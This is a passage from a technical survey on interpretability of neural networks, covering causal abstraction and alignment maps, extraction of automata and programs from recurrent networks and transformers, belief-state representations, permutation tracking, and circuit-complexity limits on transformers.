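*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction adds that information by dividing the activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable, and decoding each variable from its own group. Some activations may belong to no group. The groups correspond to Chalmers's separate regions.

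Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists use to test whether children and animals can compare relations. Given two pairs of items, the subject must say whether both pairs match or both differ. For bits, a machine with two intermediate variables can do this:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Their network first computes the differences within each pair:

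h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

With d₁ = h₁ + h₂ and d₂ = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

(The published weights have +0.99 here, but the example works only with −0.99.) The decoding sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y = 0.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the hidden values are 0, 0, 0, 1, which decode to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. The output is y = 0.01, so C = 0. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with 0 and 1, their values on an input that starts 0, 1, then d₁ = d₂ = 1, so y = 0 and C = 1. Setting B₁ to 0 in the machine, with B₂ still 0, also gives C = 1.

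The same holds for every such swap, because when the inputs are bits, d₁ and d₂ can only be 0 or 1, and y is 0 when they are equal and 0.01 when they differ. This proof covers only hidden values that some input produces. If an experimenter sets h₁ to 1,000 and h₂ to 0 while d₂ = 1, then y is about 8, so C = 0 although both pairs decode as different.

Trained networks rarely divide this neatly into groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the pair task in which no grouping of neurons matched the machine, because each neuron helped store several variables. Rotating the hidden layer's vector space put the variables in separate coordinates. For trained networks, the definition therefore has to allow a change of coordinates before the grouping.

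### Unrestricted alignment maps

An alignment map φ is an invertible function that changes the coordinates of a network's hidden vectors. To test one, an experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and applies φ to both hidden vectors. The experimenter then copies the coordinates assigned to one variable of the proposed computation from the source to the base, applies φ⁻¹, and runs the remaining layers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the output the computation predicts. In practice, experimenters train φ to maximize this accuracy.

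If φ may be any invertible function, the test is nearly empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some φ then aligns a network perfectly with every algorithm for its task. They assume that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- from every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output
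- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers. Ordinary runs produce only countably many vectors, while there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can map each vector to coordinates that individually identify it. Each coordinate then contains everything about the input, and the algorithm's variables can be decoded from it. Swapping coordinates between different runs produces a combination that occurs in no ordinary run. φ⁻¹ can map this combination to any unused vector that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

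In effect, φ stores a list of correct answers. This is similar to the fake implementation in which every component copies all the others, but it avoids the explosion in size because one real number can hold an unlimited record.

In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a computer learned such maps, and some succeeded even where the theorem doesn't apply. With a ten-layer non-linear map, a small network trained on the pair task matched the two-variable machine almost perfectly at every layer. With linear maps, the match was much worse at the third layer, so the apparent location of the variables in the network depended on the type of map. With random weights, the network couldn't do the task, but the most complex map tested still scored over 80%.

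The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Anna and Ben met. Ben gave the keys to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

An untrained transformer's random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, so the input can be recovered from the activations. The alignment map can then compute the answer itself and pick a vector that makes the later layers output it. A high score can therefore reflect a computation done by the map rather than the network.

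### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, especially rotations. The next layer's weights can easily read information stored along a direction, so this restriction favours information that the network can use. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map's score roughly followed the model's progress during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout.

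But requiring linearity excludes some real implementations. The base-4 stack keeps all its symbols in one number, so no rotation can give two of them separate coordinates. Some trained recurrent networks also store sequences in a non-linear "onion" code, in which a vector's magnitude indicates a symbol's position.

Linear maps can also allow false implementations. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the machine. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the maps to rotations reduces this risk, but rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues also found linear maps that scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part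 of the task.

Another option is to limit how much computing the map may do. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues similarly that the philosophical versions of this problem fail on grounds of computational complexity. Nobody knows where the limit should be for networks. Even when the map is limited to eight layers, untrained language models can still count as implementing the computation.

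A limit can also exclude too much. For the pair task, Sutter and colleagues tested a machine that copies the first item and then computes the answer directly. Every map, including the ten-layer one, scored about 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network preserved the first item but the map was too small to use it. Geiger and colleagues say that even reversible networks, the type used for these non-linear maps, could not learn the required interventions, but that is true only of the machine that copies the first item.

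One could require the map to generalise, since a map that has only memorised answers should fail on new inputs. Ordinary test data is too weak for this, because the perfect scores on untrained language models were on sentences the map had not seen in training. The learned map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

A test can also be too demanding. A test at depth 13 would reject the stack description of the 32-bit bracket checker, even though that description is correct up to depth 12. The inputs on which a decoding must work are therefore part of the claim that a network implements a computation.

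Finally, one could also require that the network itself use the decoded value. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes D₁, which is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and separately computes the final answer D₂ from all four bits. It outputs D₂ and never uses D₁. But B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂, so a change of variables turns this circuit into the two-variable machine. Setting B₁ to 0 then requires setting D₁ to 0 and also replacing the rule for D₂ with one that checks whether A₃ and A₄ differ. If the circuit must use D₁ in ordinary runs, it does not count as implementing the two-variable machine in this way.

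The same requirement wrongly excludes Chalmers's prime tester, which performs a real calculation although the result never affects its output. If "use" means only that an intervention changes the output as predicted, the requirement also admits the untrained language models.

Geiger and colleagues add that a representation must be able to be wrong. This requires some tolerance for inexact matches. If a network fails on one input, a machine with that failure built in matches it exactly, and measured against that machine the network made no mistake. The untidy network from the first section fails to compute the maximum at (10, 0), but it matches its own three linear formulas everywhere on the square. We can call its output an error only if we prefer the simpler description, "it computes the maximum", to the exact one.

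None of these restrictions separates real from fake implementations in every case. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous without an assumption about how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues still accept the unrestricted definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains a network's behaviour. The two positions have much the same consequence for predicting what a network will do on new inputs, because a match that depends on an arbitrary map gives no reason to expect the match to hold on those inputs.

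### Encoding a proposition

Researchers who combine neural networks with logic also ask when a network encodes a statement such as "if A, then C". In *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) map each state of the network to information about which statements are true. In their definition, the network encodes a set of rules if the states it settles into, taken together, give the assignments of true and false that satisfy the rules.

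Their first example has three rules: C is true if A is true, C is true if B is true, and A is true. The network has neurons A, B and C and a hidden neuron h, each of which is 0 or 1. At every update, A becomes 1 and B becomes 0. The neuron h becomes 1 if A or B was 1, and C becomes 1 if h was 1. Starting from (A, B, h, C) = (0, 1, 0, 1), the network moves to (1, 0, 1, 0) and then to (1, 0, 1, 1), where it stays. It reaches this state from any starting state within three updates, since A and B are correct after one, h after two and C after three.

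The final state makes A and C true and B false. In ordinary logic, the rules don't determine whether B is true, so they also have a model in which all three are true. The network encodes the rules only under the convention of logic programming, which treats a statement as false unless the rules establish it. Some other approaches use networks that minimise an energy function, and match the function's minima to the models. Others match the models to the states with non-zero probability. Odense and d'Avila Garcez's framework covers all of these approaches.

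If only the final state counted, a network with no connections in which neurons A and C were always 1 and B was always 0 would encode the same rules. An intervention that holds A at 0 distinguishes the two networks. C then goes to 0 in the original network, as the rules predict once A is no longer given, but stays at 1 in the unconnected one.

### When two networks share an interpretation

We can also ask whether two networks work in the same way without first saying how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Comparing whole sets of implementations avoids the known problem that one network can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several parts of a network.

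Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva's test samples them. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If p is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is

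1 − |2p − 1|

The score is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer half the time, in which case we can't tell the networks apart by their activations.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflects broader similarities between methods.

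They then compared Pythia with GPT-2, an older family of language models, on the task of naming who receives an object. Other researchers had found that the two families use different internal mechanisms for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs from different families scored higher, for unclear reasons. If the test is right, an analyst could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

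Whether two interpretations are equivalent depends on which alignment maps one allows. Sutter and colleagues proved that if every map is allowed, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it, which makes all interpretations equivalent. At the other extreme, if the interpretation is the network's full wiring and only one map is allowed, only an exact copy counts as an implementation. Sun and Toneva's linear measure falls between these extremes, and it may miss a shared method that two networks store in different non-linear codes.

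## State encodings found in trained networks

Nobody chooses the state encoding of a trained network, so an analyst has to search for one. A state is decodable if a simple map recovers it from the activations, including on inputs that the analyst didn't use to fit the map. To show that the network also uses the state, the analyst usually has to intervene on the activations.

### Extracting finite automata

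The earliest searches were for finite automata in recurrent networks. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden neuron into equal intervals and treated every resulting box as a state. With two intervals per neuron, a network with 50 hidden neurons has 2⁵⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁵.

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, avoids the boxes by learning an automaton from questions about its behaviour. It needs a teacher who can answer two types of question. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton and asks for a counterexample, meaning a string on which the proposal is wrong. Suppose the teacher is a network that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s:

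1. L* asks about the empty string, which the network rejects. The empty string stands for the starting state.
2. L* extends it by each symbol. The network rejects 0, so L* assumes that reading 0 leads back to the starting state. The network accepts 1, so reading 1 must lead to a new state.
3. L* extends the string 1 by each symbol. The network accepts 10, so L* assumes that reading 0 leaves the new state unchanged. The network rejects 11, so reading 1 leads back to the start.
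4. Every transition now leads to a known state, and L* proposes this two-state automaton. The teacher finds no counterexample, so L* stops after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

Counterexamples help L* separate states that give the same answer. If the network accepts strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by three, it rejects both 1 and 11, and L* at first treats them as leading to the same state. The proposed automaton then rejects every string that contains a 1, and the teacher can reply with the counterexample 111. L* now also compares the network's answers after adding another 1 to each string. The network rejects 11 but accepts 111, so 1 and 11 must lead to different states.

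*Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a version of L* for learning an automaton with n states and k input symbols. It needs on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries and about n equivalence queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. With two symbols and 10,000 states, the kn² term alone is 200 million.

Running a network on a string answers a membership query, but no practical method answers equivalence queries exactly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton. They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, starting with only one, and treat each region as a state. Their program explores both automata in parallel. When two strings reach the same region but different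 states of the L* automaton, the program finds a continuation that separates those two states and runs the network on both strings with the continuation added. If the L* automaton disagrees with the network on either extended string, that string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the program splits it in two.

Weiss and colleagues tested their method on GRUs and LSTMs, two recurrent designs with gates that control what stays in memory. They trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and, allowing 30 seconds per extraction, recovered the exact target from 36 of them. On networks where their method found automata of about 10 states, the 1996 method often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

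They also trained networks on about 44,600 strings of letters and brackets, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton L* proposed handled balanced brackets up to a fixed depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, to a maximum of 8. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted.

Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The search soon found that the network accepted the invalid address "25.net". After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time. L* does not allow for noise, so every irregular mistake a network makes can add states to the automaton.

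L* builds its automaton from the network's outputs, so even a correct automaton doesn't show how the network stores the states. The regions provide a rough decoding, but Weiss and colleagues did not test the effect of moving a hidden vector from one region to another.

A transformer has no hidden vector that it carries from one symbol to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the vector just before the output layer instead. They trained one-layer transformers on 32-bit strings, with three runs for each of seven languages. For six of the languages, they recovered the exact target in 17 of 18 runs.

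The seventh language was the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. On average, these transformers made their first mistake after about 17 bits, and near length 100 they were right 46% of the time. L* still returned the correct two-state automaton in two of the three runs, because the search for counterexamples had covered only short strings. Near length 100, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers about half the time, so an automaton that correctly recognizes the language can still fail to describe the network it was extracted from.

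Extraction also revealed a flaw in the common practice of training only on accepted strings. Transformers trained this way never learned the state an automaton enters after an irreparable error. For example, those trained only on strings of 1s also accepted strings containing 0s.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) describes another method that simulates the transformer as a machine with continuous states, then applies L* to the simulation. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting states belong to the simulation and need not match anything in the transformer.

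The L* algorithm queries every symbol in every state, so it can't handle infinite alphabets such as vectors of real numbers. The method in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) can, because it learns from recorded runs and merges states whose hidden vectors are close together. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) extracts automata that also produce output strings, but notes that earlier studies found accurate extraction much harder with gated networks.

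*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler method for a recurrent network that outputs, after every bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The method treats every hidden vector the network reaches as a state. If further inputs lead only to vectors already reached, these states form a complete automaton that reproduces the network's outputs on strings of any length. In that case, a separate test of whether the network uses the states is unnecessary, because its later outputs depend on earlier inputs only through the hidden vector.

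### From hidden vectors to Python

A list of states can be exact and still hard to read. The method MIPS, by Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, tries to turn a recurrent network into a short Python program:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest that is right on the whole test set.
2. Simplify its weights with changes of coordinates that leave its outputs the same, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
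3. Group the hidden vectors into clusters and look for a code that turns each cluster into a few bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate how these values change with each input, and search for the shortest formulas that fit the table.

To find encoded integers, MIPS looks for hidden values that lie on evenly spaced points. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5. They equal 1.5n + 0.2 for n = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network encodes those integers. With several hidden neurons, the points form a slanted grid, and each point encodes several integers.

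For bits, MIPS expects 2ᵇ clusters for b bits. A network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit had four clusters, which encode an output bit and a carry bit. If x and y are the next two digits, the program that MIPS found is

output′ = carry XOR x XOR y
carry′ = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

This is the method children learn for adding on paper, applied to binary numbers. MIPS finds the code by trying every assignment of clusters to bit strings. There are 24 assignments for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

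The simplification step can matter a lot. With it, the program for adding the last five numbers stores those numbers and adds them up, rather than using formulas with constants such as 190 and 480.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write the program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that it didn't. The results differ sharply by the type of formula:

| Formula that MIPS had to find | Tasks | Solved | A task it failed |
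|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on integers | 18 | 17 | motion in a magnetic field |
| Boolean, on bits | 15 | 10 | parity of the last four bits |
| Other formulas on integers | 27 | 5 | largest number so far |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 | detecting palindromes |

All 62 networks were correct on their test data, so the failures come from the extraction. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes. In some networks the points almost form a grid, but noise or non-linearity puts a few wrong integers in the table, so no simple formula fits. This happened with the task of computing |current number| − |previous number|. Other networks, such as those that report the most frequent number so far, use continuous values, which MIPS cannot represent.

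Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the Python program was right on every test. This criterion tests only the program, which could in principle follow different steps from the network's. They also used a verification tool to prove the addition program correct for all binary numbers, but that proof doesn't cover the network either. The case that the network uses the encoded values is based on their accounting for the whole hidden vector, up to noise, and not on an intervention.

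### Belief states

A network that predicts random sequences may need to track what an ideal observer would believe. A hidden Markov model generates such sequences. It has a finite number of states, and at each step it moves to a state at random and emits a token. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This distribution is the observer's belief state. Let Tₓ(i, j) be the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. On seeing x, the observer replaces the belief b with b′ by Bayes' rule:

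b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / Σᵢₖ b(i) Tₓ(i, k)

The belief state is thus the configuration of another machine, whose step is this update. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate it with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit forever. The observer doesn't know at first where in the cycle the process is:

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 1 |
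|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of these beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. After 1, 0, 1, the observer knows that a 0 will follow the random bit. A network that discarded these differences would make worse predictions one step later.

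An observer's belief about which of three hidden states a process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. In the Mess3 process, each hidden state has its own most likely token, A, B or C. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner, and B and C do the same for the other two corners. There are nine smaller regions after two tokens, 27 after three, and so on, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

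Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3 tokens, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The map's output reproduced the fractal, even on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and refitted the map, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of fitting.

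In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so Mess3 cannot be used to test whether the network stores more than its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The network encoded all 36 linearly across its layers taken together, but not in any single layer. Distances between the encoded beliefs closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains) and only loosely followed those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

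Shai and colleagues say that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs. A hand-built transformer solves the three-bit process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so linear encoding isn't necessary for the task.

Bayes' rule computes each belief from the one before, whereas an attention layer handles all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer still computes the beliefs for Mess3. Attention starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one. The corrections shrink with distance, and in the network they examined most closely, each further step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. The resulting sums form a fractal that differs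 from the correct belief fractal, and the ReLU network after the attention layer turns it into the correct one. They derived the attention pattern and the correction vectors from the theory, and the trained weights matched both closely. This match explains how the network computes the beliefs, but it doesn't test what happens when the beliefs are altered.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, intervened on ordinary language models. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt. Linear maps recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Some of this score has other causes, because for most processes the maps also did well on sequences in which each letter depended only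 on the previous one.

Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the residual stream that encodes the belief at the last ten positions. In the later layers, this moved the models' predictions to those that the new belief implies. Substituting a randomly chosen belief didn't have this effect. The result was weaker for the smallest model. A belief determines the next-token probabilities, so changing the belief changes them too. The intervention therefore shows that the models use the part of the belief that concerns the next token, but not whether they use the rest. The researchers could alter the rest separately, but they didn't establish whether it affects predictions further ahead.

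Evidence from natural text is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of a language model's activations for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. All eight candidates that qualified for a steering test gave positive results, but so did control clusters, with similar scores. Position inside the shape also had a significant predictive advantage in only one candidate. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved surfaces that encode a model's beliefs about a distribution's mean and standard deviation. Interventions that followed the curve changed the intended belief with fewer side effects than interventions along a straight line.

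### Tracking permutations

Many tasks reduce to finding the final order of a row of objects after repeated shuffles, including the simulation of any finite automaton if there are at least five objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every permutation.

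They considered four methods that a model might use:

- A sequential method applies one more permutation in each layer, so it needs about 100 layers.
- A parallel method finds the answer in a fixed number of layers. Such a method exists for three objects.
- An associative method combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers cover 128 permutations.
- A parity-associative method first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the rest by combining permutations as in the associative method.

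Linear maps fitted to each layer helped to distinguish the candidate methods. In every model, the number of positions whose state was decodable grew roughly exponentially with depth, as it would under either of the two associative methods. The parity was decodable from early layers on in some models, but only in the last layer or not at all in others.

For the second test, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation, ran the model again, and restored the original activations in one layer at every position up to some point (a prefix). If this brought back the original answer, the answer still depended on information stored in those positions. In later layers, restoring a short prefix had no effect, because later positions had already received the information they used from it. The length of the prefix that could be restored without effect grew exponentially with depth. In the models with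 early parity, restoring a medium-length prefix recovered everything about the answer except its parity.

On long sequences, models that used the parity method still gave the right parity after they began to get the order wrong. The other models began to get both wrong at the same length, but they usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. Only the parity models had attention heads that picked out permutations with an odd number of swaps.

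These signs agreed within each model, and none of the models showed the sequential or the fully parallel method. Li and colleagues caution that the signs are necessary but not sufficient for the corresponding methods. Restoring activations is an intervention, so it shows that the models use information from particular positions and layers, but it doesn't identify which part of a vector encodes the state.

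Models with the same architecture could learn different methods if they saw the training data in different orders. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative method, while models that had not been pretrained tended to learn the parity method. A period of training on parity alone could switch a pretrained model to the parity method.

Some transformers still rely on the parity shortcut after long training. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on permutations of four objects for five million updates. The model reliably gave the exact order for only the first nine permutations. From the 17th to the 100th, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. Parity leaves 12 of the 24 orders possible, and the model picked the correct one of these 8.28% of the time, close to the 1/12 (8.33%) expected from guessing.

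The same pattern appeared when all the permutations were even, which made parity useless. Four objects have 12 even permutations, which fall into three classes of four. The class of the final arrangement doesn't depend on the order in which the permutations are applied. The transformer predicted the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact arrangement 24.98% of the time. Zhang and Li prove that no predictor that ignores the order of its inputs can do much better on long sequences. Reshuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed their transformers' predictions.

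Zhang and Li trained six recurrent networks, all GRUs or LSTMs, on the 60 even permutations of five objects. All six went through a stage in which they tracked the places of only two objects. There are 20 possible pairs of places, and each fits three of the 60 permutations, so the networks were right about a third of the time. Later in training, all six reached nearly perfect accuracy, although one then lost it.

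Zhang and Li averaged the hidden vectors for each of these 20 partial states to find how the networks encoded them. In four of the networks, the averages lay in three dimensions, almost exactly at the 20 corners of a regular dodecahedron. Each input permutation mapped the dodecahedron onto itself, for instance by rotating it 72°.

To test whether the networks use this code, the experimenters copied only the components in these few dimensions from one run into another, then continued with the second run's inputs. For the next 50 inputs, between 90.0% and 99.9% of the predictions matched the copied state as those inputs updated it. When they copied all the other components instead, at least 89% of the predictions still followed the second run's original state. This is close to a direct test of the equation that defines a state encoding, since the network correctly updated an inserted code step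 after step.

A single component can sometimes track state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), networks were trained to follow variables through Python code that shuffles their values. One version of DeltaNet, a recurrent network whose memory is a matrix, learned this reliably from next-token prediction, while transformers needed the correct state as a training signal at every step. Only one attention-like head in the DeltaNet consistently used an update strength of 2, which lets an update swap two stored values. This head is therefore probably the tracker, though replacing the state itself would give stronger evidence.

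Large language models can also write intermediate states as text instead of holding the whole computation in activations, but this doesn't make them reliable. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), ten models had to follow 1,000 room swaps in each of five documents. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one.

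## What each architecture can and cannot compute

In the experiments on permutations, recurrent networks learned to track five objects almost perfectly, while transformers used methods that failed on long sequences. This is partly because a recurrent network applies its update once per item, so a longer input gets a longer computation, while a transformer sends every input through the same number of layers. Theorists have used this difference to prove limits that hold for every choice of weights.

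These limits apply when inputs can be any length, because a large enough network could store all the answers if inputs had a maximum length. Recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine, but those with a fixed number format are finite automata. The corresponding results for transformers depend on more assumptions.

### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops that takes a fixed number n of bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Handling inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each n. Two classes matter most here:

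- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs.
- NC¹ contains the problems that families of polynomial size can solve if their depth may grow in proportion to log n. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs each.

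Multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC⁰, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰ and every regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise).

These definitions allow the circuits for different lengths to be unrelated, so a family could even have the answers to an undecidable question about n built in. The usual remedy, stated in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), is to require that a Turing machine can answer questions about the circuit for length n, such as whether one gate feeds into another, in time proportional to log n. A family that meets this condition is called uniform.

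Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, prove that every log-precision transformer computes a function in uniform TC⁰. They assume that:

- the number of layers and the weights are the same for every input length
- on an input of n tokens, each number in the computation has at most c·log n bits, for some constant c
- attention takes a weighted average over positions, as softmax does
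- the transformer answers at once, without generating text that it then reads.

The proof replaces each component of the transformer with a constant-depth circuit. Attention adds up n numbers, which such circuits can do only with majority gates. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

The analysis assumes that precision grows with the input, which real number formats don't do, because a fixed format gives a bound too strict to be useful. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), Chiang, Cholak and Pillay prove that fixed-precision transformers cannot recognise strings of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s. Yet trained transformers learn a harder, three-symbol version of this task at practical lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the discrepancy to a limit on how many tokens a head can spread its attention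 over. In the usual 16-bit format that limit is about 67 million tokens, so the stricter bound takes effect only on longer inputs. In an 8-bit format the limit is about 2,000 tokens.

### The same bound as a logic

Uniform TC⁰ has a second description that doesn't mention circuits. In first-order logic with majority, or FO(M), variables stand for positions in a string. The formula a(i) means that position i holds the symbol a. Formulas can compare positions, read the binary digits of a position's number, and use "and", "or", "not", ∃ ("for some position") and ∀ ("for every position"). The new ingredient is the quantifier M, where Mi. φ means that at least half of all positions i satisfy φ. Merrill and Sabharwal give a sentence for the strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's:

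(Mi. a(i)) ∧ (Mj. b(j)) ∧ ¬∃k ∃ℓ (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

The first two parts require at least half of the symbols to be a's and at least half to be b's, so the string must have equal numbers of each. The third part rules out any b before an a. The string aaabbbbb fails the first part because only three of its eight symbols are a's.

FO(M) defines exactly the languages in uniform TC⁰. For every log-precision transformer, there is therefore a single FO(M) sentence that gives the same answer as the transformer on strings of every length. Strobl and colleagues point out that circuits resemble transformers more closely, but that a logic is easier to adjust to get an exact match, for instance by removing a quantifier. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that without M, the logic defines AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates.

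Some consequences of the bound don't depend on any unproved assumption. For example, no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, which is the number of ways to pick 1s so that each row and each column contains exactly one of them.

The theorem shows that every such transformer has an equivalent FO(M) sentence, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent transformer. A transformer's equivalent sentence also need not explain how the transformer works. For example, because integer division is one of the hardest problems in the class, the theorem implies that a transformer's answer always equals one bit of the quotient of two numbers that first-order formulas define from the input.

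### An exact match for hard attention

For a simpler type of transformer, researchers know exactly which languages it can recognise. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, study transformers in which:

- attention is hard, and ties for the highest score go to the leftmost or the rightmost position
- a mask lets each position attend only to positions on one side of it, and never to itself
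- the tokens carry no information about their position.

A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using only union, concatenation and complement, where the complement of a set contains all the strings not in it. Regular expressions also have a star, which means "repeat any number of times", but some languages usually written with a star can be defined without it. For example, (ab)\* contains the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on. A nonempty string of a's and b's belongs to it if it starts with a, ends with b, and never contains aa or bb. Complements can express all of these conditions, so (ab)\* is star-free. The language (aa)\*, which contains the strings with an even number of a's and nothing else, is not star-free, because star-free expressions can describe the order and adjacency of symbols but cannot express counting modulo 2.

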